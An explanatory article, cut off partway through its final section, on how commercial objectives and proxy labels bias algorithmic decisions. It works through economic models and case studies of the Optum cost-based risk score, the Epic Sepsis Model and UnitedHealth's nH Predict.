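# Algorithmic decision-making and the profit motive: how commercial incentives introduce bias and unpredictability into AI decisions

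## What a firm tells its algorithm to maximise, and where that departs from the public interest

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make choices about people, or to produce scores that other people act on. It helps decide who gets a loan, which patients get extra care, who sees a job advert and what rent a landlord asks. Many of these systems learn from records of past cases, and private companies build and run a large share of them. A company wants such a system to earn or save money. This often suits the people affected too, since a lender loses money when a borrower defaults and a shop loses money when its customers leave, but sometimes it conflicts with their interests. Researchers, courts and regulators disagree about how much of the resulting harm comes from the profit motive and how much from poor data, careless design, or weaknesses that human decision-makers share.

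### The parts of an automated decision

A bank that automates its loan approvals starts with data, such as past borrowers' income, debts and years in the job. It chooses a label, the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure searches for the formula that best predicts the label from the rest of the record. For a new applicant, the formula gives a prediction, such as a 0.83 chance of repayment. The bank then needs a decision rule to turn this prediction into an action, such as approving everyone above a threshold.

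The objective function is the quantity that designers set a system to maximise or minimise. A loan system usually has one for each stage. Training minimises prediction error, and the bank then picks the threshold that brings in the most profit. Discussing his book on the subject with the Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre on inequality, the economist Maximilian Kasy defines AI as building automated decision systems "to maximize some measurable reward". The reward has to be measurable, but firms do not observe illness, talent or satisfaction directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

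Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, reduces the matter to one question that he thinks any informed citizen can ask about an algorithm: "What objective is being maximized, based on what data, over what choices?" Commercial interest can enter through the objective, the data or the choices.

A system that maximises accuracy in effect treats every correct prediction as equally valuable, which is a judgement about whose outcomes count. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, describe a school that has money to help some students pass an exit exam and trains a model to predict which students the help will work for. Even an excellent model contains nothing about how much passing would be worth to each student, or who ends up with the benefits.

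### A private objective and a social one

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turned this into a model with two parties. A designer maximises a private objective. A policymaker, whom economists call the social planner, maximises social welfare, meaning the gains and losses of everyone whom a decision affects, added up with stated weights. There are more applicants than places, and someone has to choose among them by their characteristics w and their group g. The planner looks for the rule that makes this sum as large as possible:

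Σ ψ(g) · θ(g, w) · t(g, w) · P(g, w)

Here θ is the average outcome that matters (productivity on the job, repayment of the loan) among people of that type, t is their chance of admission, P is their share of the population, and ψ is the weight the planner puts on their group. The private designer maximises the same sum with its own weights, and the difference in weights is the only source of conflict between private and public interest.

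The model's first result concerns biased data. Suppose an employer wants productive workers but has only old performance reviews, written by managers who marked one group down. A fair-minded planner would still train the most accurate predictor of those reviews that she could, using every characteristic, including group membership. She would then adjust the predictions for what she believes about the managers and set a lower threshold for the group she wants to favour. Her concern for equity changes the decision rule but not the training. She would ignore the reviews only if she thought they carried no information about productivity.

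This result assumes that the planner has some idea of how the data are misleading and is free to set different thresholds for different groups. A planner who has not noticed that medical spending understates how ill some patients are, the flaw in a widely studied hospital risk score, cannot correct for it.

In the regulation half of the model, private firms make the decisions, and some of them dislike the disadvantaged group and give it a lower weight. The regulator can only control which characteristics firms may use. When humans decide, each extra characteristic helps unprejudiced firms predict better but also lets prejudiced firms use it as a stand-in for group membership, so some discrimination always remains. When firms use algorithms and must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can see which characteristics actually predict the outcome. She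 permits those and bans group membership, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. Disclosure of the decision rule alone doesn't help her, because she still cannot tell why it includes a given characteristic. Rambachan and colleagues call full disclosure an algorithmic audit, but "audit" more often means any test of an algorithm's behaviour by people outside the team that runs it, who may get far less access.

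That encouraging conclusion depends on an assumption, which the paper calls strong, that a firm without prejudice has exactly the planner's weights. The model therefore allows for harm from prejudice but not from the pursuit of profit. A lender that treated every group identically and made its money from defaults would pass the audit. Rambachan and colleagues offer their results as a baseline, so that anyone who expects a different conclusion has to say which assumption to change. To account for the profit motive, the one to change is the assumption that an unprejudiced firm shares the planner's weights.

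In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) come closer to the commercial case by studying a regulator who oversees a lender with different aims and a model she can only partly inspect. They find that requiring a model simple enough to read in full needlessly reduces accuracy if the gap in aims is limited and the best predictor is complex. Audits can help, but tools that explain a model's average behaviour generally do worse than tools that target the specific way the lender's interest diverges from the regulator's, such as an excess of false positives or a racial disparity.

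### A lender's threshold

The firm's objective and the public interest can diverge widely even when the predictions stay the same. For example, a lender might earn $100 if a borrower repays and lose $400 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of repayment is p, the lender's expected profit is 100p − 400(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.8.

Suppose a borrower who repays gains $150 from having had the loan, and one who defaults suffers $200 of harm. The loan's total value to lender and borrower is then 250p − 600(1 − p), so the social threshold is 600/850, or about 0.71. The lender is too cautious by this standard. It turns down an applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying because the loan would lose it $25 on average, even though the applicant would gain $62.50 on average.

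If default does $1,500 of harm, because borrowers lose their car and then their job, the social threshold rises to about 0.88 and the lender approves too many loans. If the lender can also collect $300 in fees from those who default, its loss on a bad loan shrinks to $100 and its own threshold drops to 0.5. The social threshold stays the same, because the fee only moves money from borrower to lender.

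| | Lender if repaid / in default | Borrower if repaid / in default | Lender's threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest harm from default | +$100 / −$400 | +$150 / −$200 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Severe harm from default | +$100 / −$400 | +$150 / −$1,500 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Modest harm, $300 fee | +$100 / −$100 | +$150 / −$500 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Severe harm, $300 fee | +$100 / −$100 | +$150 / −$1,800 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

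In the third row, the lender expects to make $20 on an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying. The borrower expects to lose $110, so the two together are $90 worse off. The predictions are equally accurate in all four rows, so a data scientist who checked the model's error rate would find nothing wrong with any of them.

The social thresholds count a dollar to the lender and a dollar to the borrower equally, and a planner who gave the borrower more weight would set different thresholds. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) generalises this. If each person has a profit score and a welfare score, the best policy approves everyone for whom (1 − α) × profit + α × welfare is at least zero, where α is the weight on welfare, from 0 (profit only) to 1 (welfare only). The lender's rule is α = 0, and the equal-dollar rule is α = ½.

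They also show that the trade-off has diminishing returns, with the first dollars of profit a firm gives up producing the largest gains in welfare. Using data on roughly 40,000 videos that YouTube had promoted, they calculated that a mixed objective could raise average video quality substantially with an almost negligible loss of engagement. The calculation used existing records and was not tested on a live feed, but it suggests that a firm that maximises profit may be doing harm it could avoid by giving up very little of that profit.

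### What a measured target crowds out

The lender at least knows its own profit, but most objectives are less complete. Economists worked out the consequences for human employees long before anyone applied them to software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not capture.

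The opponents are right under three assumptions. The tasks must compete for the same effort, so that an hour spent on one makes an hour on the other harder. One task must be impossible to measure, and the job must be worth nothing without it. And the worker must be willing to do a reasonable amount without a bonus. The best contract is then a flat wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk, because any bonus on the measured task leads the worker to put all their effort into it.

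The advice depends on assumptions about how the tasks interact. When only one of two tasks is measurable, the best bonus depends on B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes the other harder, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, C₁₂ is negative and the case for the bonus is stronger. If work on one task makes the other hard enough, the best bonus can be negative.

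Software does not tire, so its tasks compete for whatever the system allocates, such as places on a programme, slots on a screen or minutes of a reviewer's time. Software is the harder case in one respect, because an optimiser gives no weight to anything its objective omits, whereas a teacher on a flat wage may still care about pupils' curiosity.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an objective that mentions only some of the attributes people care about. It proves that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum, because any resources keeping it higher could go to the target instead. The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares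 can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective.

Suppose the feed begins with revenue and engagement at 2 each and the other two measures at 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. As the system raises its two targets evenly, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5, so an early test would show an improvement. The total then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

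If diversity and well-being can go no lower than zero, the damage stops there. The paper's stronger theorem, that optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily badly off, needs more:

- Resources are limited, so that past some point gains in one attribute come out of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each attribute is worth less and less relative to its cost as it grows.
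- At least one omitted attribute has a very low floor.
- The optimisation runs on indefinitely with nobody changing the objective.

Real firms routinely break the last condition, and doing so is one of the two remedies the paper proposes. If designers revise the objective at regular intervals, and the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than they can react, each round can improve the outcome. The other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Small errors in an objective can also be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on proxy rewards, constructs a case in which the objective slightly rewards a step on the way to the goal, and the best policy under that objective is to stay on that step forever.

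Neither the multitask model nor the incomplete-objective model requires a profit motive. In both, the harm falls on the party that set the objective, the employer or the designer, and a charity with a bad proxy would suffer in the same way. The profit motive affects whether a firm corrects its objective. A firm has good reason to revise the objective if the neglected attribute eventually costs it money, because bored users leave, but it has no commercial reason to do so if community well-being falls and revenue does not.

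### When profit and welfare coincide

Economists have a serious argument that all this should be rare. Under competition and full information, self-interested firms and customers reach outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the lender example, the lender refused a worthwhile loan to the applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying. That applicant could offer an extra $40 on repayment, after which the lender expects to make $5 and the borrower still expects to gain $32.50. The applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying and a possible $300 fee expects to lose $110, and would turn the loan down if they knew this. With free bargaining and full knowledge, people make every loan whose total value is positive and no others, and competition stops any one lender from keeping most of the gain.

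Rosenfeld and Xu accept the general argument and list the ways in which markets that run on predictions can fall short of it. In terms of the lender:

- Information is lopsided. The lender has the repayment estimate and the fee schedule in front of it, and the borrower may have neither.
- There are externalities, costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the party making the decision. If $1,300 of the $1,500 harm falls on relatives, a borrower with a 0.85 chance of repaying gladly accepts a loan that loses $72.50 overall.
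- One lender may have market power, so that a borrower who dislikes the terms has nowhere to go.
- Several lenders may collude and offer the same bad terms.
- Some benefits are public goods, which help everyone and which no single firm earns enough from to supply.

Even a market that worked perfectly would not settle how the gains should be shared, since an efficient outcome can be very unequal. For recommendation systems, Rosenfeld and Xu think the answer to whether the market maximises welfare is "likely negative", though they do not test this in their position paper. They also sort systems into "aligned" ones, typical of governments and nonprofits, and "misaligned" ones, more common in commerce. This assumes, perhaps too generously, that governments usually pursue the public interest.

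A recent version of the optimistic case relies on competition between AI providers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user can do as well by consulting several misaligned models as by consulting one perfectly aligned model, provided that the user's interest is close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. For example, a doctor could consult models from rival drug companies, each biased towards its owner's drug, and the biases would cancel. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) uses a similar condition for many users at once. This kind of condition is much weaker than requiring any one company to act in users' interests, but it fails when every provider is biased in the same direction. If all lenders collect fees from defaulters, averaging their advice will not produce a warning against borrowing.

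The political response a person favours depends largely on how many of these failures they expect to find and how fixable they think the failures are. In a passage that Autor quotes, Kasy argues that as long as AI serves profit, aligning AI with social welfare means aligning profit with social welfare, and that this requires leverage over the profits of whoever controls the systems. Autor expects this to make many readers uncomfortable. Someone who thinks the failures are few would rather require disclosure of the fee.

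### Two meanings of bias and two of unpredictability

"Bias" can mean two things. Group disparity is a systematic difference in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, who are alike in what should matter. A tilt toward the firm is a systematic error or choice that favours the firm's earnings over the person decided about, whatever group that person belongs to. The lender with the $300 fee has a tilt, but it may still treat groups alike. The employer with prejudiced performance reviews has a group disparity that doesn't favour its earnings, since it is turning away good workers at its own expense.

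Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that research on fair algorithms has looked for bias in a way that cannot detect bias in the objective itself. He imagines a company that promotes the staff whom an algorithm expects to add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the algorithm predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to be caring for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit as intended. In a second example, a university lowers its admission cutoff for an under-represented minority, and an auditor finds that it discriminates. Most common definitions of fairness, he says, would support both verdicts. They require equal treatment for people of equal merit and define merit as contribution to the decision-maker's objective, so for a company, bias means a departure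 from profit maximisation.

He backs this with a proof that assumes each candidate is either worth hiring or not. As the firm's profits approach what it would earn if it knew which candidates were worth hiring, the gaps between groups shrink to zero under several standard definitions of fairness, including equal error rates and equal success rates among those hired. The exception is demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in every group regardless of merit.

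The proof carries less weight in practice than it may appear to, because its benchmark is a firm that never makes a mistake, and real firms fall some way short of that. Suppose 2% of a firm's decisions are wrong, and all the errors are rejections of qualified minority candidates, who make up 5% of applicants. The firm then rejects 40% of those candidates, which a standard fairness test would rightly catch. Kasy himself lists mismeasured outcomes and unrepresentative data among the reasons actual systems fall short of that benchmark.

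His main point still holds, that passing such a test does not show whether the objective was a good one. He wants researchers to estimate how a decision procedure affects people's welfare, both within and between groups. Somebody would then have to measure welfare and choose the weights, and people would disagree about those choices instead.

Unpredictability can also mean either that the people affected cannot foresee what an algorithm will decide or that the firm itself cannot. An applicant whom the lender refused last year and approved this year, because the fee was introduced in between, has not changed and has no way to work out what did. The lender, if it uses a plain threshold, can predict both decisions perfectly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, even the designer knows only that the target will go up, not what else the system will do. A firm can profit from a customer's ignorance,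 but surprises from its own algorithm usually harm it.

### What a claim of profit-caused harm has to show

A company that makes money and an algorithm that hurts people do not together prove that the one caused the other. The claim needs three links:

1. An incentive. The firm earns or saves money through the thing that does the harm.
2. A choice about design or deployment that the firm made because of that incentive: a label, an objective, a threshold, a decision to keep running a system after warnings.
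3. A harm that another choice would have avoided.

The lender with the fee meets all three conditions if its records show that it cut the threshold because defaults had become cheap. The applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying would have been better off under the old rule. The employer with biased reviews does not meet the incentive condition. The cautious lender who refuses the applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying has an incentive and made a choice, but it could have avoided the refusal only if someone could cover the $25 expected loss, through a higher price or a subsidy.

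The way a firm gets paid usually makes the incentive easy to identify. Evidence for the choice tends to lie in internal documents or in the timing of a change. The avoidable harm is often the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A loan officer on commission might have approved the same bad loans without any software, so comparisons between human and algorithmic lenders are relevant.

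## Hospital risk scores that predicted cost instead of illness

An unusually well-documented case of harm from the choice of a label comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses, who get a dedicated team of nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to identify the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

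Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' medical records, which outside researchers rarely get together. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent their primary care doctor background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

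At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Using earlier research on blood sugar and death rates, the researchers calculated that the diabetes gap alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

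The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase is a more reliable measure of the gap than of what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses already in the records and a real algorithm has to forecast them.

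### Why an accurate cost prediction is a biased health prediction

The developer chose to train the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

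However, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less after accounting for which illnesses they had. Their bills were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work even if they have insurance, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with Black doctors took up more preventive care.

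A simplified example shows how the spending gap biases the score. Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly bill, and a Black patient's yearly bill is $1,800 lower than that of a White patient with the same conditions.

1. A White patient with four conditions costs $7,200, and a Black patient with four conditions costs $5,400.
2. A model that predicts both bills perfectly gives the White patient the higher score, although the two are equally ill.
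3. A Black patient reaches a predicted cost of $7,200 only with a fifth condition.
4. If the hospital sets its threshold at $7,200, it admits White patients with four conditions and turns away Black patients with four.

Let R be the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions. The score is fair as a prediction of cost, because average cost at a given score is the same for both groups (E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]). But at the same score, Black patients have more chronic conditions on average (E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]). A more accurate cost model would not close this gap, because the gap comes from the costs themselves. Leaving out race does not close it either, because last year's claims already reflect the care that patients did or did not get.

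An auditor who compared predicted with actual cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Such an audit takes the decision-maker's objective as given, which is Kasy's objection to standard fairness tests.

### What a different label changed

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table gives results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in the third of the data that the researchers had held back for testing.

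| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for noticeably less of total spending than the group selected by predicted cost, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending and more of the illness.

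Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the original score, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

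The study did not name the algorithm's manufacturer, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, which later faced a separate dispute over denied rehabilitation care. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said that the cost model was one of many elements in selecting patients and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise", but at the hospital studied, that expertise hardly changed the racial make-up of the programme.

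After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it privately repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers worked unpaid, and the aim was to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

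### How far the profit motive explains the label

The hospital's patients were in risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains if its patients cost less than expected and loses if they cost more. Buyers with these contracts want to spend less, so a score that finds expensive patients appeals to them. Cost was also convenient because, as Obermeyer pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), it summarises a patient's needs in one number, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

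However, organisations without shareholders also chose to predict cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had developed similar algorithms, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used ones by how well they predicted cost. This is evidence against shareholder profit as the explanation, but weaker evidence against financial pressure in general, since a non-profit hospital with a risk-based contract also gains when its patients cost less.

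The label experiment is a better test. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like primary care. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. The patients ranked highest by the model that predicted avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the model that predicted total costs. The first group was also 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% of the second.

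Total cost was therefore probably a poor label even for the buyer's finances, assuming that a programme saves more money when its patients have more avoidable costs. The choice looks more like habit and convenience than a decision to put earnings ahead of patients' health. It produced a disparity between groups that did not clearly favour the firm. Another label would have avoided much of the harm, but there is little evidence that a commercial incentive led the developer to choose total cost.

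### Responses to cost-based scores since 2019

Within days, New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem with it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Their letter described the discriminatory results as unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. By that standard, the company's motive would not matter. Business Insider reported that Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate how algorithms discriminate against marginalised communities.

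Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested its own risk scores for racial bias using measures similar to those in the hospital study. Its models leave out past costs to avoid inflating the scores of patients who used a lot of care because the care was poor. This removes one way unequal spending can affect a score, but such a model can still be trained to predict future costs.

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect a bad label before it is used in a product. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets*, estimate how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If two groups with the same label need very different amounts, the label may mean different things for them. On 1,024 patient records, the estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by almost 40%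 when "high-risk" was defined by total cost, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero when it was defined by chronic conditions. The researchers already knew about this bias, but they also report finding a new one in predictions of mortality from a national health survey.

In early 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services was still asking for views on AI in clinical care. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) urged the department to put patient protections ahead of faster adoption.

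### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of hospitals also adopted a sepsis alarm that, unlike the cost score, was poor at predicting what it was built to predict. They adopted it before independent researchers had published a test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a company unrelated to the privacy group, sells the electronic records software that many US hospitals use, and released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of it in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes, and staff get an alert when the score exceeds a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not have to pass a Food and Drug Administration review, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

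In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They covered 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, which sent alerts at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended. Their published figures imply these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
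| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, 83%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, 12%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis, 95%. That is only two percentage points higher than a model that flagged no one would have achieved, because 93% of all the hospitalisations involved no sepsis.

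Unlike those four measures, the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The researchers found 0.63. Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021).

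Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed, and the area under the curve could not have changed.

Epic's better point was that the alarm is meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers treated this as a failure because it was only 7% of the cases, while Epic cited it as a success in the statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile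 depends on how much work the alerts cause and whether staff start to ignore them.

### Why the vendor's accuracy figures were higher

The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, "based on billing codes alone", was imprecise. Billing codes record what the hospital did and charged for.

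The model's inputs had a similar flaw because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that responds to the order adds no new information. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, but 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis were also excluded. Those signs came before the formal criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, so the last figure matters most for judging an early warning.

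### Payments, secrecy and the second version

Epic did not charge for the model, but it ran an "honor roll" that paid hospitals for adopting predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades. The medical news site STAT found that some health systems had received up to $1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (2021). Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and that the sepsis model it required could be Epic's, a competitor's or the hospital's own. It added that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at one health system that used its model and by 7% at another. Such figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because a hospital that introduces an alarm may change its sepsis routines at the same time.

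The payments gave hospitals a reason to install a sepsis model regardless of how well it worked, so wide adoption was weak evidence of quality. None of this proves that Epic released a model it knew to be poor, or that commercial pressure caused its design errors.

Secrecy made the errors harder to find. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic disputed that the model was secret, since hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could look up its accuracy, but people who weren't customers had no such access. The formula alone would not have exposed the problems with the sepsis model or the cost score. The researchers had to compare scores with what happened to patients, which they could do because they had access to a hospital's records. Hospitals have those records but commonly install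 sepsis tools without making this comparison.

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, and hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients.

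The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. They found no sign that the new model worked disproportionately worse for any racial group.

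False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could not have predicted how many cases it would catch. At Michigan, the researchers also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count.

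A meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026) that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. However, Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

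## UnitedHealth, nH Predict and denied rehabilitation care

UnitedHealth Group, the parent of Optum, also owns naviHealth, which manages the care of people leaving hospital. Insurers hire naviHealth to review whether they should pay for a patient's stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, and for how long. Its software, nH Predict, forecasts how many days a patient will stay in a nursing facility. Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it lets those forecasts replace doctors' judgement, which the company denies. The financial incentive is much clearer here than it was for the hospital risk score, but it is harder to establish how much of the harm the algorithm caused.

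### What a private Medicare plan saves by refusing care

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and other providers for the services they supply. More than half of those eligible now choose Medicare Advantage instead, in which a private insurer receives a set payment for each member and must cover almost everything that traditional Medicare covers.

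UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing, explains how Medicare sets the payment. Medicare calculates a benchmark for each county, an estimate of the monthly cost of a member's care. The insurer bids its own projected cost, adjusted for how ill its members are. If the bid is below the benchmark, the insurer returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits, such as dental care, which attract new members. Once the year begins, any care the insurer does not pay for adds to its earnings.

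Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place for insurers to save money. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907. At those prices, an insurer would save about $12,743 each time a patient went home instead. Private plans negotiate their own rates, so their actual savings differ, but home visits would still cost less even if a plan got a sizeable discount on facility stays. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, cost even more, at about $24,000 a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

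Some of this saving may be good for everyone, since a refusal harms only patients who needed the facility. Traditional Medicare gives facilities an incentive to provide too much care, and Congress created the private plans partly to contain costs. The subcommittee's report itself cites research, including a 2018 study of hip fractures, in which private-plan members used less of this care and did as well or better afterwards.

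### From forecast to target

nH Predict compares a new patient with similar past patients in skilled nursing facilities. It estimates the length of stay, the amount of therapy, how much the patient's functioning will improve, the risk of a return to hospital and the help needed at home. In one report that the subcommittee obtained, the forecast for a patient admitted on June 3, 2019 was 16.6 days. The patient's attorney said that naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. The patient probably belonged to another insurer, because UnitedHealth says it began using the tool for its own plans that July.

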